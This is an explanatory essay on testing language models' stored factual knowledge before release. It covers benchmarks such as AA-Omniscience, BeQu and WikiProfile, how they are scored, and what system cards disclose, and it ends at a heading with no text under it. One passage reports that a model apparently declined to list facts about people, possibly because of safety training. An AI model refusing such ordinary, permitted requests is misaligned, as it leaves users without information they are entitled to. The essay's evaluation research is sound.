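# Measuring what a language model knows before release: missing, unrecalled and outdated facts

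## What it means for a model to know a fact, and why this is tested before release

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and in the process picks up many facts, such as capitals, birthdays, chemical formulas and the line-ups of bands. The trained model can then answer many questions without consulting a document or the internet. The facts it can use in this way are its stored knowledge, which researchers often call parametric knowledge because it is held in the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

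A language model's stored knowledge has gaps, and parts of it are out of date. Developers and outside evaluators try to find these weaknesses before release because users cannot tell from a fluent answer whether it is based on a fact, and because different weaknesses need different fixes. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) opens with the example "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The club was in Manchester and the answer is Oasis. If a model answers "The Stone Roses", the wrong answer alone does not show why the model failed.

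### How a fact gets into the parameters

Training consists of one exercise, repeated an enormous number of times. The model receives the opening of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. The training program compares those probabilities with the word that actually follows, then nudges the parameters so that this word becomes slightly more probable next time. In symbols, the model estimates the probability of a passage of N words as

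$$p(w_1,\ldots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N} p(w_t \mid w_1,\ldots,w_{t-1})$$

where each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. Training pushes this product up across the whole body of text.

Suppose the passage is an article with the sentence "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk". To predict "Boardwalk" well, the parameters must carry some trace of the link between the band and the club. The model learns this link through small adjustments to its parameters during training. A fact that recurs in thousands of documents leads to thousands of adjustments, while a long-tail fact, one that appears rarely in the training text, leads to only a few. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, pointed out that this kind of training doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any given fact. Word order also matters, because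 the sentence trains the model to go from the band to the club, while the Boardwalk question requires it to go from the club to the band.

After this stage, known as pretraining, developers train the model further to follow instructions and hold a conversation (post-training). Then the parameters stop changing. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training data end, and the declared cutoff is the date the developer announces. Tests sometimes find that a model's knowledge thins out earlier, at a date researchers call the effective cutoff. One likely reason is that people go on writing about an event for years, so the training data contain less about the last months before the cutoff. Oasis first played the Boardwalk in August 1991, long before any current model's cutoff, but a concert held last month may fall after it.

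### From fill-in-the-blank tests to closed-book questions

Systematic testing of stored facts began with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Models such as BERT learned by guessing hidden words in sentences, and the paper turned that exercise into a test called LAMA, with items such as "Dante was born in ____". The paper defines a model as knowing a fact if it can fill the blank correctly. BERT-large, the biggest model in the comparison, ranked the right word first for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata. It scored 74.5% on relations that pair one thing with one other, such as countries and capitals, and 1.4% on birth dates, which were in a separate, smaller set.

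A baseline that always gives the most common answer for each type of relation scores 22.0% on the same facts, so a good part of BERT's 32.3% may not come from knowledge of the particular case. Petroni and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that BERT had learned only which words tend to appear together.

A few months later, Roberts and colleagues used ordinary questions instead of blanks. Earlier question-answering systems could usually search an encyclopedia, but theirs had to answer without one. This task is still known by the name they gave it, closed-book question answering. Their model, T5, first learned to restore missing stretches of text and then trained on questions paired with answers. The largest version (11 billion parameters) answered more questions correctly than the smallest (220 million), scoring 50.1 against 29.1 on TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites.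 Extra training on sentences with the names and dates blanked out raised the largest version's score to 60.5.

A weakness of both kinds of test is that they usually word each question in only one way. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) showed how much the wording can affect the results. BERT's top answer for "DirectX is developed by ____" was Intel, but when "created" replaced "developed", its top answer was Microsoft, which is correct. For the positions of football players, changing "plays in" to "plays at" raised accuracy by 23.2 points. Across the Wikidata facts in LAMA, the smaller BERT model scored 31.1% with the original hand-written sentences, 34.1% with the best single set of replacements, and 39.6% when the researchers combined several wordings. Because the model itself did not change, any one score is a lower bound on what it has stored,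 as Petroni and colleagues had already acknowledged.

It is harder to say how far the true figure is above this lower bound. When Jiang and colleagues also counted a fact as known if any one of their prompts produced it, the score rose to 52.6%. But with dozens of attempts, some correct answers will be lucky, especially where a few answers are very common. French, for example, was the correct answer to more than half of the questions about people's native languages.

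Models have become less sensitive to wording since then, but they are still affected by it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tested this on multiple-choice questions by rephrasing only the wrong options, which should make no difference to a model that knows the right answer. Accuracy on a school science test fell by 12 to 13% in models of one to eight billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, also showed small but visible gaps.

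### Sampling and grading the answers

Chance enters as well as wording. A model produces probabilities, and the software that runs it usually draws the next word at random in proportion to them, so the same question can get different answers on different tries. Calderon and colleagues deal with this by collecting eight answers to every question. A grader, in their case another language model, compares each one with the answer key and labels it correct, incorrect, partially correct, or other, a label that covers refusals and answers it cannot check. The grade for the question is

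$$g = \frac{c}{c+i}$$

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Say a model answers the Boardwalk question with "Oasis" six times, "The Stone Roses" once, and "a rock band from Manchester" once. The vague answer drops out and the grade is 6/7, or 0.86. The model passes, since the threshold is 0.5.

The formula also drops abstentions, so a model that says "I don't know" seven times and "Oasis" once gets a perfect grade. This did little harm in this study, because the dropped answers made up less than 5% of the total. In a test where models abstain often, the formula would inflate the grades of cautious models.

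Calderon and colleagues also distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model encodes a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one setting close to the original text, for instance when it is given the article on Oasis up to the words "first gig at the" and has to continue. It knows the fact only if it correctly answers all four of a set of questions, two that ask for the club and two that ask for the band, each worded differently. This standard is much stricter than the single fill-in-the-blank test of 2019, and a model can easily encode a fact without knowing it.

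### Five causes of a wrong answer

At least five faults could have produced "The Stone Roses", or a wrong answer to a close variant of the question.

The fact may be missing from the model's parameters, perhaps because no training document mentioned the gig, or because only a few did and the model was too small to retain it. Fixing this requires wider training data or a larger model, and both mean returning to pretraining. Someone with access to the training text could search it for the gig, but the leading developers do not publish theirs. *NanoKnow* (2026) instead studied nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. At every size, the models were more accurate on questions whose answers appeared in that text.

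The parameters may also hold an old version of the fact. This can't happen with the Boardwalk question, since a band has only one first gig, but it can happen with the question of whether Oasis still performs. The group split up in 2009 and returned to the stage in 2025, so a model trained mostly on text from the years between may well answer that the band no longer exists. That answer is outdated, meaning that it was once correct but no longer is. A developer can address this through continued pretraining on newer text, by knowledge editing (changing a chosen fact through a targeted alteration of the parameters), or by having the model look up current information.

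A model that has stored a fact but can't recall it looks the same from outside as one that never learned it. For example, a model may complete "Oasis played their first gig at the" with "Boardwalk" but fail to name the band when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Researchers call this pattern the reversal curse. Training such a model on more articles about Oasis would help little, because it already has the fact. Calderon and colleagues recommend working on post-training instead, or letting the model think, which means generating text to work on the question before giving a final answer.

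A model can recall the right facts and still reach a wrong answer through faulty reasoning. For example, a model might be asked how old the singer Liam Gallagher was at that first gig. Gallagher was born in September 1972 and the gig was in August 1991, so he was 18. A model that recalls both dates but subtracts only the years will answer 19. To correct this kind of error, the developer has to improve how the model handles intermediate steps.

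Finally, automatic marking may reject correct answers. Roberts and colleagues checked 150 rejected answers by hand and found that only 62% were wrong. In 20 cases the model had given the right answer in other words. In another 20 the answer key left out acceptable answers. For example, it listed only "Florida" as the place where the US launches space shuttles, so the marking rejected a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center. A further 17 questions, such as who the secretary of state for Northern Ireland is, had no definite answer without a date or other context. Allowing for these cases, the researchers estimated the model's true score at 57.8, compared with a score in the mid-thirties from automatic marking.

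Answer keys have improved since 2020, but evaluators still cannot take them on trust. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt OpenAI's widely used test SimpleQA as a set of 1,000 questions, partly because some of the original labels were incorrect. If a question asks which famous band made its debut at the Boardwalk, and the key misses a second band that also did, a model that names the second band loses the point unfairly. Evaluators should then correct the test rather than the model.

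### What developers disclose

These repairs happen at different stages of building a model, which is the practical reason for testing before release. A developer can still adjust post-training then, connect the model to a search tool, or warn users about a weak area, but filling a large gap in pretraining may have to wait for the next model. Developers publish part of what they find in release documents called system cards or model cards. Three from September 2026 differ considerably in what they report about stored knowledge.

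Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and summarizes results on closed-book factual questions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars. The count of correct answers alone would have looked like progress. But a higher count does not show that the newer model has more facts stored, because a model that used to decline the Boardwalk question and now guesses will sometimes say "Oasis" with no change in what its parameters hold.

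Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, but adds that in some domains the model's knowledge may stop at January 2025, 14 months earlier. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists the card as updated on 2 September 2026. The warning would be more helpful if it named the domains.

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training data as diverse and filtered, but gives no cutoff date. OpenAI's launch announcement did include a hallucination rate, which measures how often the model makes things up. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) tracked this rate through archived copies of the announcement. It was 4.2% on the afternoon of 3 September, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next evening. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few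 percentage points with the exact model version and set-up, and that its changes were fixes.

Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card leaves out even the number of test items for this evaluation. Without that number, readers cannot judge the difference between 2% and 4.2%. It amounts to about two answers in a test of 100, which could easily be noise, but 220 answers in a test of 10,000. A single rate also combines all five causes in one figure, as a net accuracy score does.

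### Three views of what a wrong answer shows

Researchers and developers disagree about which cause of wrong answers matters most, and so about what to work on. Some think models answer wrongly mostly because they lack the facts. This fits the findings that larger T5 models scored higher and that the nanochat models did better on questions their training text had covered. People who hold this view want larger models and better data, and they treat a closed-book score as a rough measure of what the parameters contain.

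Others hold that the best models' failures are mostly failures of recall. Calderon and Yona (2026) argue this in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a shorter account of the research behind the Boardwalk question. In their test, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall more than a quarter of them without thinking. If they are right, a closed-book score is a poor measure of what a model encodes, and developers should put less effort into adding facts and more into helping models recall the ones they already encode.

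On the third view, the inventory of facts a model holds is of secondary importance, because the model can look facts up. It hardly matters whether the parameters link Oasis to the Boardwalk, as long as the model can find a page that does and read it correctly. Every nanochat model became much more accurate when given a passage containing the answer, although the relative gain was smaller for the larger models. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymized text so that they retain as few facts as possible. A version with three billion parameters scored 3.8% on LAMA, against 40.3% for the same design with ordinary training. When models of this kind answered from a supplied text, their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

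## The view that wrong answers mostly show missing knowledge

Language models do worse on facts that were rare in their training text, and larger models answer more questions correctly. Both patterns support the view that models answer wrongly mostly because they lack the facts. If this view is right, an evaluator can ask enough questions across enough subjects and use the scores to find where the model lacks knowledge.

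### Rare facts and larger models

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mention both the subject of a question and its answer (for the Boardwalk question, both the club and Oasis). The open 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around ten such documents, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Rare facts might also be harder for some other reason, so the researchers deleted the relevant documents for some questions and retrained a model. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is direct evidence that missing text leads to wrong answers.

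Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2023), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, created roughly 14,000 questions and used Wikipedia page views to measure how popular each question's subject was. Accuracy was again lower for less popular subjects. Larger models did better mainly on the popular subjects and improved little on the obscure ones. This fits the view that wrong answers mostly show missing knowledge, but it suggests that increasing model size alone won't fill the gaps.

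The models in both studies answered immediately, without reasoning first. Some of the rare facts they missed may have been stored in their parameters but hard to recall.

### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a large current attempt to map gaps in what models know. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, has 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; humanities and social sciences; health; law; software engineering; and science, engineering and mathematics. The company chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages.

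An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or threw out the ambiguous ones. For example, a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had too many possible answers, so the agent specified a Privy Council case from 2020. The agent also dropped questions about the sources themselves, such as the date of the last change to the Python documentation. Fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so an early knowledge cutoff explains few of the misses.

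The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader model then labels the answer correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partially correct.

Three scores come out of these labels. With c correct, p partially correct and i incorrect answers, and a abstentions, they are

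$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model did not get right. A model with 95 correct answers and five wrong ones therefore has a rate of 100%. The net score runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as right ones.

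Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers everything, while model B declines 40 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40 |

Model B has ten fewer right answers than model A but 30 fewer wrong ones, so its net score is 20 points higher. Accuracy alone would rank model A higher and give no reason to abstain, because wrong answers carry no penalty and guesses are sometimes right. Under the net score, a guess raises the expected score only if it has a better than even chance of being right.

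Model B's lead depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses k points instead of one, model A scores 60 − 40k and model B scores 50 − 10k, so B leads whenever k is above one third. Jackson and colleagues discuss lowering the penalty to half a point, which would leave B ahead 45 to 40. One reason to lower it is that a model scores zero by declining every question, and that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the first round. No real model came close to declining everything, and even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions.

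Accuracy is a better starting point than the net score for finding missing facts, because the net score also depends on how cautiously the model answers. Accuracy is only an approximate measure of stored knowledge, since lucky guesses raise it and abstentions lower it.

### What the scores have shown

At launch, in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, led by Claude 4.1 Opus at 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39% compared with Claude's 36%, but GPT-5 also had a hallucination rate of 81%, which gives a net score of about −10. The launch article, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported a hallucination rate of 48% for Claude.

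Artificial Analysis revised the test in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to the company's methodology page. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and others that had become too easy, added new ones, and corrected existing ones that were ambiguous or had errors. The grader is now GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models score lower on the new version because the easy questions are gone, so a drop between versions does not mean that a model has become worse.

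Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The formulas imply that out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon, with a hallucination rate of 11%, gets about 59 right and five wrong. As with models A and B, the model with more correct answers has the lower net score. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it isn't in the top three on net score, which implies that it gets fewer than half the questions right.

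A score can also rise a lot with little change in knowledge. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a large jump in its score on the original test. Most of the jump came from a fall in the hallucination rate from 92% to 51%, and accuracy rose only modestly.

For some models, it is unclear which model's knowledge the test measures. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 the highest score up to then and attributed it to accuracy, but the system had passed 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The current scores for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 also come from set-ups with a fallback model. To measure what is in one model's parameters, an evaluator would have to exclude the fallback model's answers.

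No single model led in every domain at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus was best in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in both health and science. Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science but 16th overall. These rankings can help a hospital or law firm choose between models, but they are less useful for finding one model's gaps. They are based on net scores, so a model may lead in law because it declines more questions there. They also compare models only within a domain, so a model that scores lower in law than in health may know less law, or the law questions may be harder.

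The results by size fit the missing-knowledge view well. Among models with published parameter counts, larger ones had higher accuracy but not reliably lower hallucination rates. For example, Llama 3.1 405B beat versions of Kimi K2, a larger model, on net score because it guessed less. A plausible explanation is that extra parameters let a model store more facts, while how often it declines to answer when it lacks a fact depends on how the developer trains it.

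The percentages are a poor measure of how much knowledge a model lacks overall. Artificial Analysis tested the questions on leading models and kept the set difficult, then removed the easy ones in the revision, so an accuracy of 68% doesn't mean that Fable 5.1 lacks a third of professional knowledge. The questions are also all in English and come largely from American, British and other English-language sources, so the test would miss many gaps that matter elsewhere.

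### Letting the model write everything it knows

This last weakness is part of a broader objection that any fixed set of questions can find only the gaps its authors thought to look for. If no one writes a question about Manchester's music venues, a model that knows nothing about them loses no points. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, call this availability bias, a term from psychology for relying too much on whatever comes to mind easily. To address this, they let the model choose the subjects.

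Researchers asked GPT-5-mini to write an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, without looking anything up, and to mark the names that deserved their own articles. Software removed duplicates and generic words such as "engineer" from the marked names. The model then wrote articles on the remaining names and marked further names in them. This process continued until the model had written about a million articles. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B wrote about 120,000 each.

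The researchers then checked a sample of the articles. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-nano, split each article into at most ten single claims and compared them with evidence. The search for evidence used only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence the results. The model judged each claim to be supported, refuted, or impossible to decide from the evidence.

Of 1,000 articles picked at random from GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, 567 had a counterpart on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims in those articles, refuted 1.2%, and neither supported nor refuted 30.5%. The supported share fell with distance from the starting article, from 84.6% two steps away to 56.0% six steps away, while the refuted share stayed at about 1%. For the 433 subjects without a Wikipedia page, the researchers checked 133 selected websites. These had usable evidence on 311 of the subjects and supported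 57.6% of the claims about them.

Saeed and Razniewski take this to mean that the model seldom states falsehoods, and that at a distance it has knowledge that outside sources can't confirm. The first conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a checker can refute a claim only with a source that contradicts it, and such a source rarely exists for an invented detail about a minor official. The undecided claims could be real but obscure facts or plausible inventions. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) concede in *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper about the project's website, that the evidence cannot tell them apart. On one page, about the annual meeting of a scholarly association, checking against Wikipedia left six of ten claims undecided, and the selected websites then supported five of those six, though this subject is well documented.

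A human annotator reviewed 99 of the Wikipedia verdicts, 33 with each label, and judged 37 claims supported, 24 refuted and 38 undecided. The checker seems to have labeled claims refuted too often, but its supported and undecided labels were fairly accurate. The review does not reduce the main uncertainty, which comes from the undecided claims, because a human who sees the same evidence cannot decide them either.

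The paper also compares the 68.4% with scores above 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering school and professional subjects, and concludes that benchmarks overstate how reliable models are in longer texts. The two figures are not on the same scale, because a model loses a point on MMLU when it picks the wrong option, but here it loses one even for a true statement if Wikipedia omits it.

A more basic limit of using such an encyclopedia to find missing facts is that it contains only what the model wrote. All three models started from Vannevar Bush, yet only 7.3% of the subjects appear in all three encyclopedias. Each model surely knows something about the subjects that only the others covered. Saeed and Razniewski state in the companion paper that omitting a fact is not evidence that the model lacks it.

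### Comparing what the model writes with a reference

In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) also try to measure omissions. Their benchmark, BeQu, has 10,000 subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web documents, then used a language model to extract the facts. They asked the models under test to list all the facts they could about a subject, as short statements such as "Oasis, formed in, Manchester".

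This gives two measures. Precision is the share of the model's statements that the reference documents support. The other, which the paper calls recall, is the share of the reference facts that the model's list contains. "Coverage" is a clearer name for it here, since a fact may be absent from the list for reasons other than a failure to recall it. The overall score combines precision P and coverage C as

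$$F_1=\frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

which is high only when both are high.

The researchers ran 20 models on 500 of the subjects, five times each. GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 0.378, with a precision of 67.1% and a coverage of 26.4%, though its lead over two Gemini models was too small to be meaningful. GPT-5 Nano was the most precise, at 82.7%, but covered only 8.9% of the facts in the reference documents. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest coverage, 34.9%, with a precision of 39.3%, but it still left out about two thirds of the reference facts.

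Larger models tended to score higher here too. Across the ten models with published parameter counts, the overall score had a correlation of 0.85 with the logarithm of the count. There were exceptions, such as Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but scored below a Gemma model with 12 billion.

A smaller experiment tested rare facts again, measuring a subject's popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about it. DeepSeek V3.2 covered 35% of the reference facts for the least popular subjects and 47% for the most popular, and its precision also rose. GPT-5.4's coverage rose by a similar amount, but only for the most popular group, and its precision fell. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% at every level of popularity. The 2023 pattern still appears in two of the three models, but the prompt may have contributed to it. It includes the guidance that models may know 50 to 100 facts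 about a very popular subject and as few as five or ten about a less popular one, which encourages short lists for obscure subjects.

Several of BeQu's results are evidence that low coverage overstates how many facts a model is missing. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of Claude Opus 4.6 from low to high, its coverage rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, though its parameters were the same in both runs. The model returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for only 15 at high effort. Nearly half of what it listed at high effort would have looked like missing knowledge at low effort.

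In a comparison of three models on ten kinds of subject, all three did worst on people. GPT-5.4 covered 13.5% of the reference facts about them and returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that the model was declining to discuss individuals, perhaps because of safety training. A developer who blamed missing knowledge would add biographies to the training data and probably see little change.

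The reference is incomplete. For a sample of subjects, the researchers gathered 200 documents instead of 20 and found that the smaller set held only 41% of the information in the larger one. A true statement can therefore lower a model's precision because the evidence for it is in a document that wasn't gathered. The model that judges the statements agreed with human judgments 83% of the time, which is enough to rank models whose scores are far apart but leaves doubt about any single fact.

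BeQu is more convincing on invented knowledge. It asked models about 100 made-up subjects, including an underground railway in Dresden and a "Helios Prize for Digital Arts", and told them to return an empty list if they did not know the subject. GPT-5.4 produced supposed facts about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. There was nothing to recall, so these answers can only be guesses. Fluent detail about an obscure subject is therefore poor evidence that a model has stored anything about it, which is also a reason to be wary of LLMpedia's undecided claims.

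### Searching for errors

Open-ended writing lets the model choose the subject, so the test may miss its weakest areas. An evaluator can instead search a large body of reference text for facts the model gets wrong. Testing a model on every paragraph of an encyclopedia would cost far too much, so the search has to be selective.

*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called stochastic error ascent. It tests the model with questions on a batch of passages and records which ones the model gets wrong. It then picks new passages similar to those behind the errors, first by document and then by paragraph, and repeats until the query budget runs out. If a model gets questions about the Boardwalk wrong, the next batch might include passages about other small venues in the north of England. The method also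 links related errors in a graph to show where one kind of failure leads to others.

It found 26.7% more errors than AutoBencher, an earlier system that searches for difficult topics, at about a ninth of the cost per error. It also found about 40 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery, in which one model invents tasks for another. This makes it an efficient way for a developer with limited time before release to find errors to fix.

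However, the list doesn't show how common errors are, because the search is designed to find them. A model that fails on 60% of the selected questions might fail on 10% of a random sample. The method is also better at exploring a cluster of errors than at finding an isolated error unlike those already found. And it can find only gaps in knowledge that the reference text covers.

Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, look for weak areas inside the model instead. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. For every question in a benchmark, they record how strongly each concept is active and whether the model answered correctly. They then average the results for each concept, giving more weight to questions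 where it is more active. This produces scores for thousands of concepts without anyone having to choose them in advance. Concepts that are rarely active point to areas the benchmark neglects.

The researchers applied this method to two open models and ten benchmarks. The models did worst on concepts such as politely refusing a request or setting boundaries, which suggests weaknesses of behavior more than missing facts. Many of the benchmarks had too much material on obedience and instruction-following. A developer can use the method to find concepts that a model handles badly, but someone still has to write questions to find out which facts, if any, are absent. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so outside evaluators can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

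## The view that wrong answers mostly show failed recall

The view that the best models' errors are mostly failures of recall rests largely on WikiProfile, a test Calderon and colleagues built to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but fails to produce. Other experiments also support this view, but the share of errors that comes from failed recall depends heavily on how storing a fact and knowing it are defined.

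### Five profiles of a fact

Each fact in WikiProfile links two entities in a Wikipedia text, a subject and an object that appears later. In "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the subject is Oasis and the object is the Boardwalk. The answer to a direct question is the object, and the answer to a reverse question is the subject.

Two tasks test encoding. In the first, the model receives the Wikipedia text up to the word before the object and has to continue it. Models trained for conversation sometimes continue in another plausible way, so the second task keeps the passage but ends with a direct question. Neither task allows thinking, because a model could use it to work out an answer it hasn't stored.

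Four closed-book questions, asked without the passage, test the model's knowledge. Two are direct and two are reverse. In each pair, one is worded much like Wikipedia and the other is conversational. The model answers all four with thinking and again without it.

Every task gets the grade g described earlier, based on eight attempts. The two definitions are then

$$\text{encoded: } \max_{q \in E} g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{known: } \min_{q \in Q} g(q) > 0.5$$

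where E contains the two encoding tasks and Q the four questions. The better of two grades decides whether the model encodes a fact, and the worst of four decides whether it knows it. Together they give five profiles.

| Profile | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | yes | yes or no |
| Recall with thinking | yes | no | yes |
| Recall failure | yes | no | no |
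| Encoding failure | no | no | no |
| Inference without encoding | no | no | yes |

The profile named "recall failure" covers only facts that the model gets wrong even with thinking. In the last profile, the model may have worked out the answer from other facts, or the encoding tasks may have missed a fact that the model had stored.

### How the researchers built WikiProfile

The researchers sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages and took the opening text of each. Gemini-2.5-Pro marked names, dates and other entities, then chose up to three per page that could serve as the object of a factual statement. The passage had to allow only one correct answer without giving it away. The instructions list "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, South Africa" as a bad choice, since anyone who knows where Johannesburg is can fill in "South Africa". Further checks reduced the 33,709 candidates to 12,031, and the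 researchers selected 5,000 of these, balanced by topic and answer type.

Gemini also wrote the questions. Reverse questions often needed extra detail to have a single answer. Many films may have premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, for example, so the question about *There's Still Tomorrow* also names its director, Paola Cortellesi. Gemini then searched the web for other possible answers, and the researchers dropped a fact if any question about it was ambiguous.

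About 2,200 facts remained. The researchers reviewed by hand the 237 on which four leading models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43 as poor. Because the review covered only facts that the models had failed, it could only raise their scores, by about two points at most. The final set has 2,150 facts with ten tasks each: two for encoding, four closed-book questions, and a multiple-choice version of each question.

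### One fact taken through the procedure

Suppose a model produces the following grades on the Oasis fact. The numbers are invented.

| Task | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | 3 of 8 (0.38) | – |
| Passage followed by a question | 7 of 8 (0.88) | – |
| Direct question, close to the text | 8 of 8 (1.00) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Direct question, conversational | 6 of 8 (0.75) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
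| Reverse question, close to the text | 3 of 8 (0.38) | 7 of 8 (0.88) |
| Reverse question, conversational | 5 of 8 (0.63) | 6 of 8 (0.75) |

The model encodes the fact because it passes one of the two encoding tasks. Without thinking, it fails one reverse question, so the fact does not count as known. With thinking, it passes all four questions, so the profile is recall with thinking. If thinking had raised the failed question to only four correct answers out of eight, the grade would be exactly 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold, and the profile would be recall failure.

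The model answered correctly 22 times out of 32 without thinking. Its ordinary accuracy on this fact would be 69%, but WikiProfile counts the fact as not known.

### What the models encoded and recalled

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI and collected about 4.5 million answers. The results for five of the models, as percentages of all facts, show the main pattern.

| Model | Encoded | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure |
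|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

Without thinking, Gemini-3-Pro failed to recall 26% of the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. Thinking reduced these shares to 11% and 12%. Of the facts that Gemini-3-Pro still got wrong with thinking, 87% were encoded but not recalled.

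Encoding failures fell from 85% in the Gemma model with one billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, but recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The larger model had stored many more facts that it could fail to recall.

Rarity reduced recall more than encoding. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least viewed fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most viewed fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most viewed. Earlier studies had usually taken poor results on long-tail facts as a sign that the model lacked them. According to Calderon and colleagues, the strongest models have encoded most of these facts but have trouble recalling them.

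Reverse questions were also harder, consistent with the reversal curse documented by Berglund and colleagues in 2024. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. But in multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models encode the link in both directions and fail only at recalling it in reverse.

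This conclusion goes too far. If a multiple-choice question asks who first played at the Boardwalk and lists Oasis among the options, a model can start from "Oasis" and recall the Boardwalk, using only the link from band to club. A correct answer shows that the fact is somewhere in the parameters, but not that the model has a link from club to band.

Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. It raised GPT-5's results by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap between them from nine points to two. Across the models trained to think, it recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20% of the facts they did not encode. This difference is the best evidence in the study that the encoding tasks detect stored facts, because thinking should help much less if there is nothing to recall.

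### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

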